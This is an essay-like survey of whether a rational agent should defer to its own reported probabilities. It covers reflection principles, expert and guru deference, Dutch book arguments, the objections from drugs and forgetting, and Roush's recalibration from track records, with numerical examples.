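# Should an Agent Treat Its Own Probability as Evidence?

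## What it means for an agent to condition on its own probability

Probabilistic self-deference is a proposed rule of rational belief. Under this rule, an agent that supposes its own reasoning gives a claim probability p should, on that supposition, believe the claim to degree p. The rule comes from the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and which ties a person's confidence today to the confidence she may have later. It has been debated since by philosophers who write about self-doubt and by logicians who build formal languages in which an agent can describe its own probabilities. The rule is nearly trivial for an agent with complete knowledge of its own mind, since it only requires the agent to believe what it already believes. It becomes a real demand when the agent can be unsure what its own probabilities are.

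### Credence, coherence and conditional probability

The agent can be any person or computer program that assigns to each sentence φ of some language a number P(φ) between 0 and 1, its credence in φ. A credence of 1 means certainty that φ is true, and 0 means certainty that it is false. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows Frank Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act, so someone with credence 0.75 in rain is willing to bet on rain at odds of three to one.

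An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. These laws require that P(φ) and P(not-φ) sum to 1, that logical truths have probability 1, and that P(φ or ψ) equal P(φ) plus P(ψ) minus P(φ and ψ), which avoids counting the overlap twice. The laws concern only how the credences fit together, so a coherent agent can still be wrong about nearly everything that happens.

The conditional probability P(φ | ψ) is the agent's credence in φ on the supposition that ψ is true. It equals P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ), if P(ψ) is above zero. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that the barometer will fall overnight, and credence 0.3 that it will fall and rain will follow. Its credence in rain, given a falling barometer, is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. This is also the agent's fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and is called off if the barometer doesn't fall.

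### A name for the agent's own probability

Most treatments of probability assign probabilities to sentences about things like coins and weather, but not to sentences about probability itself. To reason about its own probabilities, an agent needs a language that can express them. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) uses a standard device from mathematical logic to build one. It gives every sentence a code number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about sentences. It then adds a two-place predicate, Pr(x, y), which means that the agent's probability for the sentence with code x is y. The laws of probability apply to sentences containing this predicate as they do to any other sentence.

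R(φ) denotes the reported probability of φ, which is the number that the agent's own reasoning procedure outputs for φ. The agent may be unsure what this number is. "R(φ) = 0.9" is itself a sentence in the language, and the agent has a credence in it. The language also contains self-referential sentences, such as a sentence G equivalent to "R(G) is below ½". Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, calls a case of this kind the Probabilistic Liar.

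P(φ) is different from the agent's beliefs about R(φ). "P(φ) = 0.6" describes the agent from outside, while "R(φ) = 0.6" is a sentence the agent itself can believe, doubt or deny. Its credence in that sentence might be 0.2 even if the sentence is true. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) makes a similar distinction, using one symbol for the word "probability" inside the formal language and another for the function that interprets it.

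Roush shows how a bookmaker could measure an agent's credence in φ separately from its credence about what that credence is. The agent bets on φ and also bets on how it will bet on φ. Because the agent might distort its bet on φ to win the side bet, the bookmaker makes the stakes on φ much larger. Roush takes this remedy from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The agent can lose the side bet because its credence in φ is a contingent fact about the world, and the agent can be wrong about it.

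### How an agent can be unsure of its own number

An agent may not know its own probability because it has not finished calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we cannot predict. The input may depend on a coin toss we did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we have not had time to work out. Thinking without new observations can resolve only the uncertainty about the digit. An agent's reasoning procedure is also a computation, so the agent may know exactly which procedure it runs without knowing, before the run ends, what probability it will produce.

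Strictly speaking, only an agent that is not fully coherent can be unsure of its own probability because it lacks computing time. By the laws of probability, if one sentence implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A true statement of arithmetic follows from anything, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the right digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It must be equally sure of any true statement about the output of a program whose code and input it already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this, and ask for approximate coherence at any finite time and full coherence only in the limit of endless reasoning.

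Introspection, an agent's knowledge of its own credences, can also fail. Roush's main example is implicit bias. People who would never agree that minority candidates are less qualified still favour some résumés over others that differ only in the racial association of the name. If a credence is a disposition to act, their choices are evidence of a credence they would disown. Roush defines perfect introspection by two conditions. Confidence requires the agent to be certain, for each value one of its credences might take, either that the credence has that value or that it does not. Accuracy requires the agent to be right whenever it is certain that a credence has a given value. Roush argues that ignorance of one's own credences does not make an agent incoherent, because it is ignorance of a contingent fact.

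An agent can have partial knowledge of its own probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states a theorem about a logical inductor, a reasoner designed by Garrabrant and colleagues that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences each day. If its current probability for a sentence lies inside some interval by at least a small margin, the reasoner is nearly certain that the probability lies in that interval. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as the days pass.

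An agent may also condition on a probability it will hold in the future, which is the kind of case Van Fraassen's principle was about. Suppose a doctor now has credence 0.6 that her patient has an embolism and will rework the test results tomorrow. Even if she knows her current credence exactly, she does not know what it will be tomorrow.

### Exact self-deference, and when it is empty

Exact self-deference is the requirement that

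P(φ | R(φ) = p) = p

for every p that the agent gives some positive probability of being its number. Without the proviso the conditional probability would be undefined. When R(φ) is a later output, this is van Fraassen's reflection principle. Cieśliński and colleagues obtain the present-tense version by setting the time between the two probabilities to zero, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses that version under the names Synchronic Reflection and Self-Respect.

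Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that tomorrow's work will leave her at 0.9 or at 0.3. If she defers exactly to tomorrow's number, her credences today are these:

| | Embolism | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's number is 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Tomorrow's number is 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Her credence in an embolism given 0.9 is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, as required, and the lower row works the same way. Her credence today, 0.6, is the average of the two numbers she might reach. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) derives the general rule that, under reflection, a present probability is a mixture of the possible future ones, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. It is fine for the doctor to be sure that tomorrow's number will not be 0.6. But if R(φ) stood for her number today, the same table would contain a mistake, because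 she would be ruling out 0.6, her actual number.

In the requirement, the condition "R(φ) = p" appears only inside P, as something the agent supposes, and the agent's actual number does not enter into it. This distinguishes the requirement from the tautology that if an agent believes φ to degree p then it believes φ to degree p, although the two are easy to confuse. A coherent agent can also violate the requirement. If the top row of the table were 0.35 and 0.15, the doctor would still be coherent, but her credence in an embolism given that tomorrow's number is 0.9 would drop to 0.7.

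Now take an agent that is certain of its number. If P(R(φ) = r) = 1, then P(φ and R(φ) = r) is just P(φ), and so P(φ | R(φ) = r) is P(φ) as well. The agent has conditioned on something it already knew, and nothing moves. Every other value has probability zero, so the requirement does not apply to it. What is left is the equation P(φ) = r. If R(φ) is the agent's present number and its introspection is accurate, that equation already holds. This is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, coherence and perfect self-knowledge together imply self-deference, and why self-deference can change a belief only for an agent that does not know what the belief is. (With a future number a little content survives. An agent certain today that it will be at 0.9 tomorrow must be at 0.9 now.)

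Conditioning on its own number also makes little difference when an agent is nearly certain of it. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that its number is r, then P(φ) is a weighted average in which P(φ | R(φ) = r) has weight 0.99, so the two can differ by at most 0.01. Self-deference can therefore make a large difference only if the agent is substantially uncertain about its own number.

### Weaker requirements

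Exact self-deference has a gap. An agent might spread its credence smoothly over all the values between 0.5 and 0.7, so that each exact value has probability zero, and then the requirement never applies at all. Threshold self-deference covers such an agent:

P(φ | R(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every t whose condition has positive probability. Supposing that its number is at least 0.6, the agent must have a credence of at least 0.6. Cieśliński and colleagues report a more general principle from Campbell-Moore, on which an agent that supposes its later number lies in a given interval must have a credence in that interval. The threshold version is the case where the interval runs from t up to 1.

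When only finitely many values are possible, exact self-deference implies the threshold requirement, because an average of numbers that are all at least t is also at least t. The threshold requirement does not imply exact self-deference. The doctor could have credence 0.95 in an embolism supposing that tomorrow's number is 0.9, and 0.2 supposing that it is 0.3. She would then meet every threshold while regarding her future self as too timid. But she could not meet every threshold if she regarded the highest number she might reach as too high, because a credence of 0.7 supposing that tomorrow's number is 0.9 fails the test at t = 0.9.

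A looser requirement is that belief should only move toward the reported number, so that P(φ | R(φ) = p) lies somewhere between P(φ) and p. A doctor whose probability is 0.6 meets it if she would move to 0.8 on supposing that tomorrow's number is 0.9. Adopting the reported number outright is how one treats an expert. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose 60 per cent for rain becomes one's own. At the other extreme, a rule that Roush calls No Interference sets P(φ | R(φ) = p) equal to P(φ) for every p, so the agent's number has no bearing on φ.

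### Supposing a number and learning it

A conditional credence is part of the agent's current state. The doctor already has a credence in an embolism given that tomorrow's number is 0.9, whether or not that number ever arrives. She updates when she learns that the number is 0.9 and takes as her new credence the one she previously had on that supposition. Bayesians call this conditionalization. Self-deference constrains the conditional credence. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) likewise emphasizes that van Fraassen's principle limits what an agent may now believe about her future probabilities and does not say how to change them.

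The two can differ in practice. The doctor is unlikely to learn only her new probability, since the work that produces it will also uncover reasons. A probability may also change without an observation to condition on. The essay *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of a task that depends on factoring large numbers. An agent can know that a factoring program would give it better probabilities than it has, run the program, and revise its beliefs by thinking longer.

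If the number is the agent's present credence, updating on it can also make it out of date. Suppose an agent discovers that its credence in φ is 0.9, and that its conditional credence in φ on this supposition was 0.7. It moves to 0.7. The discovery was about its old credence, so it doesn't settle what the agent should believe on the supposition that its credence is now 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point against the hope that an agent who violates self-deference could correct this by conditioning. Any argument about updating therefore needs to specify the time R(φ) refers to.

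The difference between a conditional credence and an actual change of mind also helps explain what "reflectively consistent" means. *Reflective Bayesianism* applies the phrase to a reasoner that endorses the system of reasoning it uses. The essay takes its model from logic, where set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. People who rely on set theory still believe it is consistent, so their beliefs about the system go beyond what the system contains. Self-deference requires only a narrower sense, in which an agent is reflectively consistent when its beliefs about its own reasoning fit the reasoning it uses.

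Suppose an agent adopts whatever probability its procedure outputs, but its credence in φ, conditional on an output of 0.9, is only 0.7. When the procedure outputs 0.9, the agent will believe φ to degree 0.9, which is 0.2 more than its own opinion of the procedure supports. This mismatch can exist even if the agent's credences are coherent at every moment. The agent could remove it by trusting the procedure more or by changing the procedure. Neither guarantees accuracy, since an agent that fully trusts a very inaccurate procedure is also reflectively consistent.

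Suppose an agent's own reasoning gives a sentence φ the probability p. Positions on self-deference differ on whether the agent should treat that fact as evidence about φ strong enough to fix its credence at p, and on whether the answer can be the same for every sentence.

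## The case for treating one's own probability like a wise teacher's word

The main argument for self-deference begins with deference to someone else. A student wonders whether an unsigned painting is a Vermeer. Her teacher has examined it, knows everything about it that she knows, and reasons well about such questions. If the student supposes that her teacher's probability that it is a Vermeer is 0.9, her own credence on that supposition should also be 0.9. She would need a reason to doubt the teacher to settle on 0.7 instead, and she has none. The argument then replaces the teacher with the agent's own later or more careful reasoning.

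### Experts and gurus

The logician Haim Gaifman made this kind of deference precise in "A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities" (1988). Let T(φ) be the teacher's probability for φ. The student treats the teacher as an expert if

P(φ | T(φ) = p) = p

for every p that she gives some positive probability of being the teacher's number. The general idea of an expert function comes from Gaifman, as van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*. Van Fraassen's own reflection principle of 1984 amounts to the claim that one's future self is an expert on every subject. With R in place of T, Gaifman's condition is exact self-deference.

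In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga points out that treating someone as an expert means deferring both to her information and to her judgement, and that either may be a mistake. A weather forecaster with excellent data may be too drunk to judge it well, and a sober one may not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If the sober forecaster's probability for rain is 5 per cent, you should instead adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a guru. If X is your extra information, your credence in φ on the supposition that the guru has probabilities T should be T(φ | X).

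An agent needs this distinction between experts and gurus for its own future opinions because agents forget things. Elga's example is Joe, who had sushi for breakfast and expects that in a year he will doubt it. If Joe treats his future self as an expert, he has to start doubting now. Treating it as a guru means asking what it would believe given the memories he has this morning, and it would believe that he had sushi. Elga also describes someone waiting for a train without a watch. She is 50 per cent confident that the train will ever come, and sure that if it comes it will come in exactly an hour. After fifty-five minutes she will be only 40 per cent confident, because for all she can tell the hour is already up. She can predict this drop from the start, but it gives her no reason to be less confident now. Elga therefore adds that one should defer to what the later self would believe if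 it knew what time it was.

### A teacher who starts from the same credences

Gaifman's condition describes an attitude but doesn't show that anyone should have it. But deference to one kind of teacher follows from the laws of probability. Suppose the teacher and student began with the same credences P. The teacher then learned which of several mutually exclusive findings B₁, …, Bₙ is true, and conditioned on it. The student knows all of this except which finding the teacher learned. If it was Bᵢ, the teacher's probability for φ is P(φ | Bᵢ).

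Several findings may lead to the same number. Collect all those for which P(φ | Bᵢ) = p. The teacher's number is p exactly when one of them is true, so

P(φ and T(φ) = p) = Σ P(φ | Bᵢ) P(Bᵢ) = p Σ P(Bᵢ) = p × P(T(φ) = p),

where the sums run over the findings in the collection. Dividing both sides by P(T(φ) = p) gives Gaifman's condition. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves the same result for the case in which the teacher is the student's own later self.

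Suppose the student thinks that the teacher's verdict on the painting will be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, with chances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The middle verdict could come from either of two inconclusive findings, and she doesn't need to know which. Her credences are then these:

| Teacher's verdict | Chance of the verdict | Verdict, and a Vermeer | Verdict, and not a Vermeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
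| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Her credence before she hears anything is 0.53. She can't hold these views about the teacher and also be at 0.7.

The proof assumes that the teacher's findings are true and that the teacher knows everything the student knows. It doesn't assume that P, the credences they share, is reasonable. If P is unreasonable, the teacher's credences will be too, but the student's own credences will still require her to defer to the teacher.

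### The charge of double counting

Under self-deference, an agent's credence in φ should be 0.9 on the supposition that its own probability for φ is 0.9. Looking at the number again doesn't change the credence, so the agent doesn't count the reasons behind the number twice. It would count them twice if it did what self-deference forbids and treated its 0.9 as independent testimony favouring φ by nine to one. Its odds would then go from 9:1 to 81:1, a credence of about 0.988, and nothing would stop it from repeating the step.

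Deference also doesn't push the credence up or down before the number is known. The laws of probability require that

P(φ) = Σ P(φ | R(φ) = p) × P(R(φ) = p),

and an agent that defers simply has p as the first factor in each term. In the example, a verdict of 0.9 would raise the student's credence by 0.37. Since its chance is 0.3, it adds 0.111 to her expected change. Verdicts of 0.2 and 0.5 would lower her credence by 0.33 and 0.03, and with chances of 0.3 and 0.4 they subtract 0.111. Her average credence stays at 0.53.

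This answers the complaint but doesn't show that one should defer, because the formula holds for every coherent agent. A more sceptical student might have credences of 0.38, 0.53 and 0.68 on the three suppositions, and these also average 0.53. Van Fraassen notes that a coherent agent can defer to its future opinions, regard them as irrelevant, or give them some weight while keeping the average right. He asks why anyone who thought her future opinions irrelevant would bother to form them. That question doesn't apply to the sceptical student, who gives the verdicts some weight.

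### Putting one's own reasoning in the teacher's place

Like a teacher, an agent's later self often knows more, because by tomorrow it will have seen more. Self-deference is harder to justify when the later or fuller calculation adds only more thinking. *Reflective Bayesianism* observes that one can believe that someone else knows more without knowing what that person believes, and that one can regard a computation in the same way.

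Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that 8,051 is prime. It could settle the question by dividing 8,051 by every prime up to 89. It expects this test to output 1 (prime) with probability 0.4 and 0 (not prime) with probability 0.6, and it will believe whichever it gets. (The output is 0, because 8,051 is 83 × 97.) The agent defers to the test as the student defers to her teacher, even though the test involves no observation of the outside world.

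The proof from shared credences does not directly apply to calculation, because it assumes full coherence, and a fully coherent agent has no doubts about arithmetic to resolve. Coherence requires a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe proposals by Ian Hacking, Abram Demski and Paul Christiano to relax this rule until the agent has proved the implication. Christiano's "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics" (2014) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of logic and updates them on observations. According to *New report*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources while preserving the ability to make useful inferences.

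A local version of the proof still works, because it needs the laws of probability to hold only for φ, the possible findings and their combinations. An agent can be coherent over these sentences even if its credences in others are incoherent, and it can treat the unknown output of a calculation like an observation it hasn't made yet. But it must also trust the calculation. The agent defers to the primality test because it thinks the test is sound, and that opinion doesn't come from the proof.

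*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* considers what such trust would look like in an algorithm that believes itself to be well calibrated. Let S be the statement that the algorithm will assign A probability p at a certain time. If the algorithm gives "S and A" p times the probability it gives S, then its probability for A given S is p, which is exact self-deference. The essay examines how much such confidence a consistent reasoner can have, since one that is sure of its own correctness ends up believing everything. High confidence short of that is possible in some form. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process".

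### Where the comparison weakens

If the later calculation uses the same evidence as the present one, it has no better information, so whether the agent should defer to it depends on what Elga calls judgement. More thinking usually improves judgement, but it can also give an agent time to talk itself into a mistake. A student can compare a teacher's past verdicts with what turned out to be true. An agent can keep the same kind of record about itself, but it has to interpret that record with the faculties it is checking.

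An agent's two calculations are also more likely to share an error than a student's and a teacher's judgments are. A teacher trained elsewhere might notice that the student has mistaken a copy for an original, but the agent's second calculation will probably start from the same false assumption. If one figure in a column was copied wrongly, adding the column carefully twice will give the same wrong total. The identical starting credences that justify deference in the proof would also let a shared mistake go unnoticed.

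For a related reason, Elga doubts that anyone should defer completely outside highly idealized cases. If you learn that your forecaster is confident of snow tomorrow, you will expect snow. But if you learn that she is confident it will rain eggplants, you will conclude that she is crazy, and you should conclude the same about yourself if you learn that you will believe it. This is consistent with the proof, because someone certain that she would change her mind only by conditioning on true findings would take her future belief in falling eggplants as a sign of astonishing evidence. Nobody is that certain, which is one motive for weaker principles such as Trust, the subject of *Evidence*.

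A further difficulty arises when a person's credence in a claim bears on whether the claim is true, since the teacher's opinion cannot change who painted the picture. Van Fraassen discusses an example suggested by Christensen: suppose that the more strongly people believe they are modest, the less likely they are to be modest. A person who supposes that her credence in her own modesty is 0.9 should then think she is fairly unlikely to be modest, so exact self-deference fails. Van Fraassen replies that this concept of modesty is badly constructed, because repeated reasoning with it would force everyone to a credence of exactly ½ in being modest. He may be right about modesty, but his reply doesn't help with claims whose truth does depend on the credence. He grants in a note that paradoxes threaten an unrestricted principle, and he confines his own to a fixed stock of propositions.

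### Van Fraassen's argument and the Dutch book

Van Fraassen argues against the sceptical student's half-measures with the example of a forecaster called Piero. At six in the evening, Piero announces a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. He will revise this forecast overnight by following a manual he wrote, but under the manual's rules the morning forecast will be below 20 per cent whatever data come in. Anyone who reads the manual can see that the evening forecast is defective without waiting for the weather. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they may come to have later, which he calls the General Reflection Principle.

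He adds that an agent that changes its mind only by conditioning on evidence satisfies this principle automatically, since its present credence is an average of the later ones. Briggs reports Jonathan Weisberg's objection that this confuses the opinions an agent might actually reach with those it thinks it might reach. The two can differ if the agent is wrong about its own methods.

The general principle looks weaker than exact self-deference, and the sceptical student's credence of 0.53 does lie between 0.2 and 0.9. Van Fraassen closes the gap by applying the principle to a bet. The bet is void unless tomorrow's number for φ is p. If the number is p, the bet pays 1 − p if φ is true and costs p if φ is false. Tomorrow the agent will value this bet at zero in every case, because either it is void or its terms are exactly fair. So today's value must be zero too:

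(1 − p) × P(φ and R(φ) = p) − p × P(not-φ and R(φ) = p) = 0.

This rearranges to P(φ and R(φ) = p) = p × P(R(φ) = p), which is exact self-deference. If an agent instead takes the sceptical student's attitude towards its own future probabilities, then for p = 0.9 it values the bet today at 0.3 × (0.68 − 0.9) = −0.066, while being sure that it will value the bet at zero tomorrow. The derivation assumes that the agent will know its probability tomorrow.

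In the original argument of 1984, this mismatch leads to a loss of money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a doctor's credence in an embolism is 0.7 on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.9, and she thinks there is an even chance that it will be. Today she sells a bookmaker a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if there is an embolism, and agrees to refund the $70 if her credence tomorrow is anything other than 0.9. She also bets $10 at even odds that it will be 0.9. If it is, she will value the ticket at $90 tomorrow and be willing to buy it back at that price.

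| The doctor's gains and losses | Number is 0.9 | Number is not 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | +$70 | $0 |
| Even bet on the number | +$10 | −$10 |
| Purchase of the ticket | −$90 | $0 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

She loses $10 whether or not there is an embolism. If her conditional credence were higher than 0.9, the bookmaker would reverse every trade. In general, the loss as a share of the ticket's payout is the chance of the number times the gap between the number and the conditional credence. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1.

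Such arguments are disputed. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher held that an agent would foresee the loss and refuse the early bets. Christensen thought the loss shows only that the agent's opinions at two times disagree, which is no more irrational than two people disagreeing. Briggs replies that inference and planning need a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. By 1995 van Fraassen himself no longer wanted to base the principle on betting, because he thought doing so tied questions about opinion to an oversimplified theory of decision.

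### Forgetting and drugs

The best-known counterexamples to Reflection don't dispute the arithmetic of the Dutch book argument. In Christensen's (1991) example, a drug called LSQ makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that she will take LSQ knows what her future credence will be, and if she defers to it, she must now believe to degree 0.99 that she can fly. William Talbott's (1991) example relies on ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on 10 per cent of evenings. Your later credence that you had spaghetti tonight will be 0.10, but your credence now should be close to 1 because you can see the spaghetti.

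Van Fraassen defends the principle without amending it. If a drug or a hypnotist makes me say something, he argues, my words don't express an opinion of mine, and the principle doesn't apply to that state any more than it applies to being dead. When I control my opinions, he thinks I should commit to changing them only for good reasons. A scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that he will have the deficiency for five years, should resolve to guard against it. This advice rests on van Fraassen's view that stating one's own probability is making a commitment. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on Reflection*, contrast this with the view that it merely describes oneself. On forgetting, van Fraassen suggests that in a year I should have definite opinions about how often I ate croissants, but a completely vague one about whether I ate them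 on any particular day.

None of this handles the spaghetti example well. The forgetful diner will have a precise credence of 0.10, based on a known frequency and reasonable for someone in that position. That credence will be a genuine opinion, and a resolution made at dinner won't restore the lost memory.

Briggs amends the principle instead. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent must defer to her later credence in φ provided that she is certain of two things:

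- for any finding she might make, her later credence in φ given that finding will equal her present credence in φ given that finding;
- any finding she becomes certain of will be true.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her present credences, that her possible findings are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and that she can be sure conditioning is the right way to update. The proof from shared credences then applies, with the later self as the teacher. LSQ breaks the condition that the agent will update by conditioning if it makes people overreact to their evidence, and the condition that her evidence will be true if it makes them believe false evidence. Forgetting also breaks the conditioning requirement. Because Qualified Reflection requires the agent to know her present credences, it gives no guidance to an agent who is unsure of them.

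The amended principle still has consequences that some find hard to accept. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs holds that if she expects only true and unmisleading evidence, her credence in her hypothesis should be 0.01 on the supposition that it will later be 0.01. This seems less strange given that she is supposing she will receive strong evidence against her hypothesis.

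### Incoherence and self-doubt

Someone who violates Reflection because she expects to take LSQ can still lose money to the bookmaker. If she is still reasonable, a Dutch book doesn't always reveal incoherence. Briggs argues that some Dutch books instead reveal self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't has beliefs that cannot both be true. Believing that one holds both beliefs is different, because people do sometimes contradict themselves and one may have good evidence of doing so.

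Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by holding a set of bets fixed and asking how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the agent would not have made them. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $120 for a pair of $100 tickets, one on each. Exactly one ticket pays in any situation, so she loses $20 in all of them, and the bets reveal incoherence. Now suppose that the doctor's number tomorrow is not 0.9. The agent has refunded the ticket and lost $10 on the even bet. But if the number had been 0.9 and the patient healthy, the same two bets would have earned her $80. Because the bets don't lose money in every situation, they reveal only self-doubt.

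By the same test, Briggs finds that the parallel Dutch book against people who fail to condition on their evidence does reveal incoherence. This result assumes that the agent cannot mistake her evidence, which excludes situations where what she learned was false. Without that assumption, she could profit from the bets in some situations too. So the contrast between the two Dutch books is less secure than the simpler claim that expecting to reason badly is not itself bad reasoning.

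Qualified Reflection says nothing about an agent with even a slight doubt about her future reasoning. Elga had already complained that principles which fall silent in troublesome cases waste the future opinion, because it should still constrain the present one. Briggs fills the silence with Distorted Reflection:

P(φ | R(φ) = p) = p − Dₚ

Here R(φ) is the later credence, and Dₚ is the amount by which the agent expects p to exceed the credence that her later evidence would properly support. In an example from Maher, you are 90 per cent certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You know that he can persuade you to be certain that he knows, so if he reports heads, you will be certain of heads. But there is only a 90 per cent chance that he knows, and a further 5 per cent chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. Your present credence in heads, supposing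 that he reports heads, should therefore be 0.95, and D₁ is 0.05. For LSQ, if the drugged belief has no bearing on whether you can fly, Dₚ equals the difference between 0.99 and your present credence, and you should ignore the belief.

Briggs grants that Distorted Reflection follows from the probability laws, so it adds no constraint beyond coherence. It is useful because it separates out Dₚ, which an agent can estimate by asking whether it tends to overrate or underrate its evidence. Green and Hitchcock imagine a "Rational Joe" who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. He satisfies Reflection without thinking himself infallible. Briggs calls this something of a lucky coincidence, because it depends on Joe's having no useful information about the direction of his mistakes. The later credence can itself provide such information. Briggs observes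 that a later credence of 0.45 in a scientific hypothesis that is hard to verify may well come from sound reasoning, whereas a credence of 1 more probably comes from overconfidence.

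## The case for discounting one's own probability

Briggs's correction requires an agent to know how far off its reported probability is likely to be, and the obvious way to estimate this is from its past performance. If only 70 per cent of the claims to which an agent gave credence 0.9 have come true, its next credence of 0.9 seems to be evidence for a probability of about 0.7. On this view, an agent's own probability is evidence in the same way as a thermometer reading, and it deserves as much weight as the agent's track record supports.

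### Recalibration

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, states the view as a rule:

P(φ | R(φ) = x and Ch(φ | R(φ) = x) = y) = y

Here R(φ) is the agent's present credence in φ, and Ch(φ | R(φ) = x) is the objective probability that φ is true, given that the agent believes it to degree x. An agent that learns that its credence is x and that this objective probability is y should move its credence from x to y. Roush's example is an eyewitness who is 0.95 confident that John is the murderer and then reads research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. She should become less sure, even though she has learned nothing new about John.

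Suppose a doctor at the end of a night shift is 0.9 confident that her patient has an embolism. Hospital records show that of 40 earlier patients about whom she was equally confident when equally tired, 28, or 70 per cent, had one. If she has no better guide to her reliability, she should lower her credence to 0.7. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, with truth counting as 1 and falsehood as 0. At a true rate of 70 per cent, her average penalty for saying 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if she said ½ about every patient. Saying 0.7 reduces the penalty to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If 38 of the 40 patients had had embolisms, she should instead have raised her credence to 0.95.

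Roush derives the rule from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that one's credence in a claim, on the supposition that its objective probability is y, should be y. If the doctor's credence is 0.9, and an embolism has objective probability 0.7 when her credence is 0.9, then the objective probability of this embolism is 0.7. By the Principal Principle, her credence should be 0.7 too. Exact self-deference would keep it at 0.9 if it held regardless of what else she knew, so Roush accepts exact self-deference only with a restriction. The fact that an agent has credence x in φ is not by itself a reason to believe φ to some other degree, but it can become one when the agent also knows something about its own reliability.

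The derivation is only as good as the estimate of reliability. With 40 patients, the true rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.8, and the doctor must also decide which past patients are similar to this one in relevant ways. Roush wants the estimate to reflect everything the agent knows about how it reached its judgement, which is the right standard but hard to meet.

The rule also requires an agent that is unsure of its own credence, since Roush grants that it is coherent only without perfect introspection. The laws of probability set a tighter limit. Suppose the doctor is at 0.9, has credence 0.7 conditional on the two facts, and assigns probability c to both facts being true. Then 0.9 ≤ 0.7c + (1 − c), so c is at most ⅓. The rule therefore applies best to someone who learns something unexpected about herself. Roush is right that a doctor who stays at 0.9 while nearly sure that the objective probability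 is 0.7 violates the Principal Principle but not the laws of probability. However, this doctor's conditional credences already break the recalibration rule, so conditioning on the two facts won't bring her to 0.7.

Once the doctor is at 0.7, she could ask how reliable she is at 0.7, and so on indefinitely. Roush replies that each further step needs further evidence. For the second step, the relevant cases are those in which the doctor began at 0.9 and then recalibrated to 0.7, and she may have few or no records of these. She should stop when the records run out, which Roush suspects often happens after one step. On this diagnosis, chronic second-guessers wrongly think they are asking the same question in every round of doubt. The doctor also has a simpler reason to stop. If she recalibrates every 0.9 she assigns when tired in the same way, the patients she moves to 0.7 will be just like the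 patients in her original records, 70 per cent of whom had embolisms, so she should expect the same rate among them.

### Treating oneself like someone else

The recalibration rule is the same no matter whose credence it is applied to. If Alice is 0.9 confident of a claim, and such claims are true half the time when she is that confident, my credence in the claim should be 0.5 unless I know something else relevant. Roush treats the rule for oneself as the case in which Alice is me.

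Many philosophers resist treating their own opinions as evidence, because asking yourself what you think doesn't seem like a way of finding out about the world. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, answers them with the example of a bistro owner who likes to trick vegetarians into ordering bone marrow soup. You can't tell whether she is about to serve it to you. You learn that one of two equally good judges is confident that the soup is coming and the other is confident that it isn't, and you give some weight to both. Then you discover that you are the second judge. If your own opinion were no evidence, this discovery would have to make you more confident that the soup is coming, even though you have learned nothing new about the soup or about how well either judge reasons.

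### Whether rationality demands self-respect

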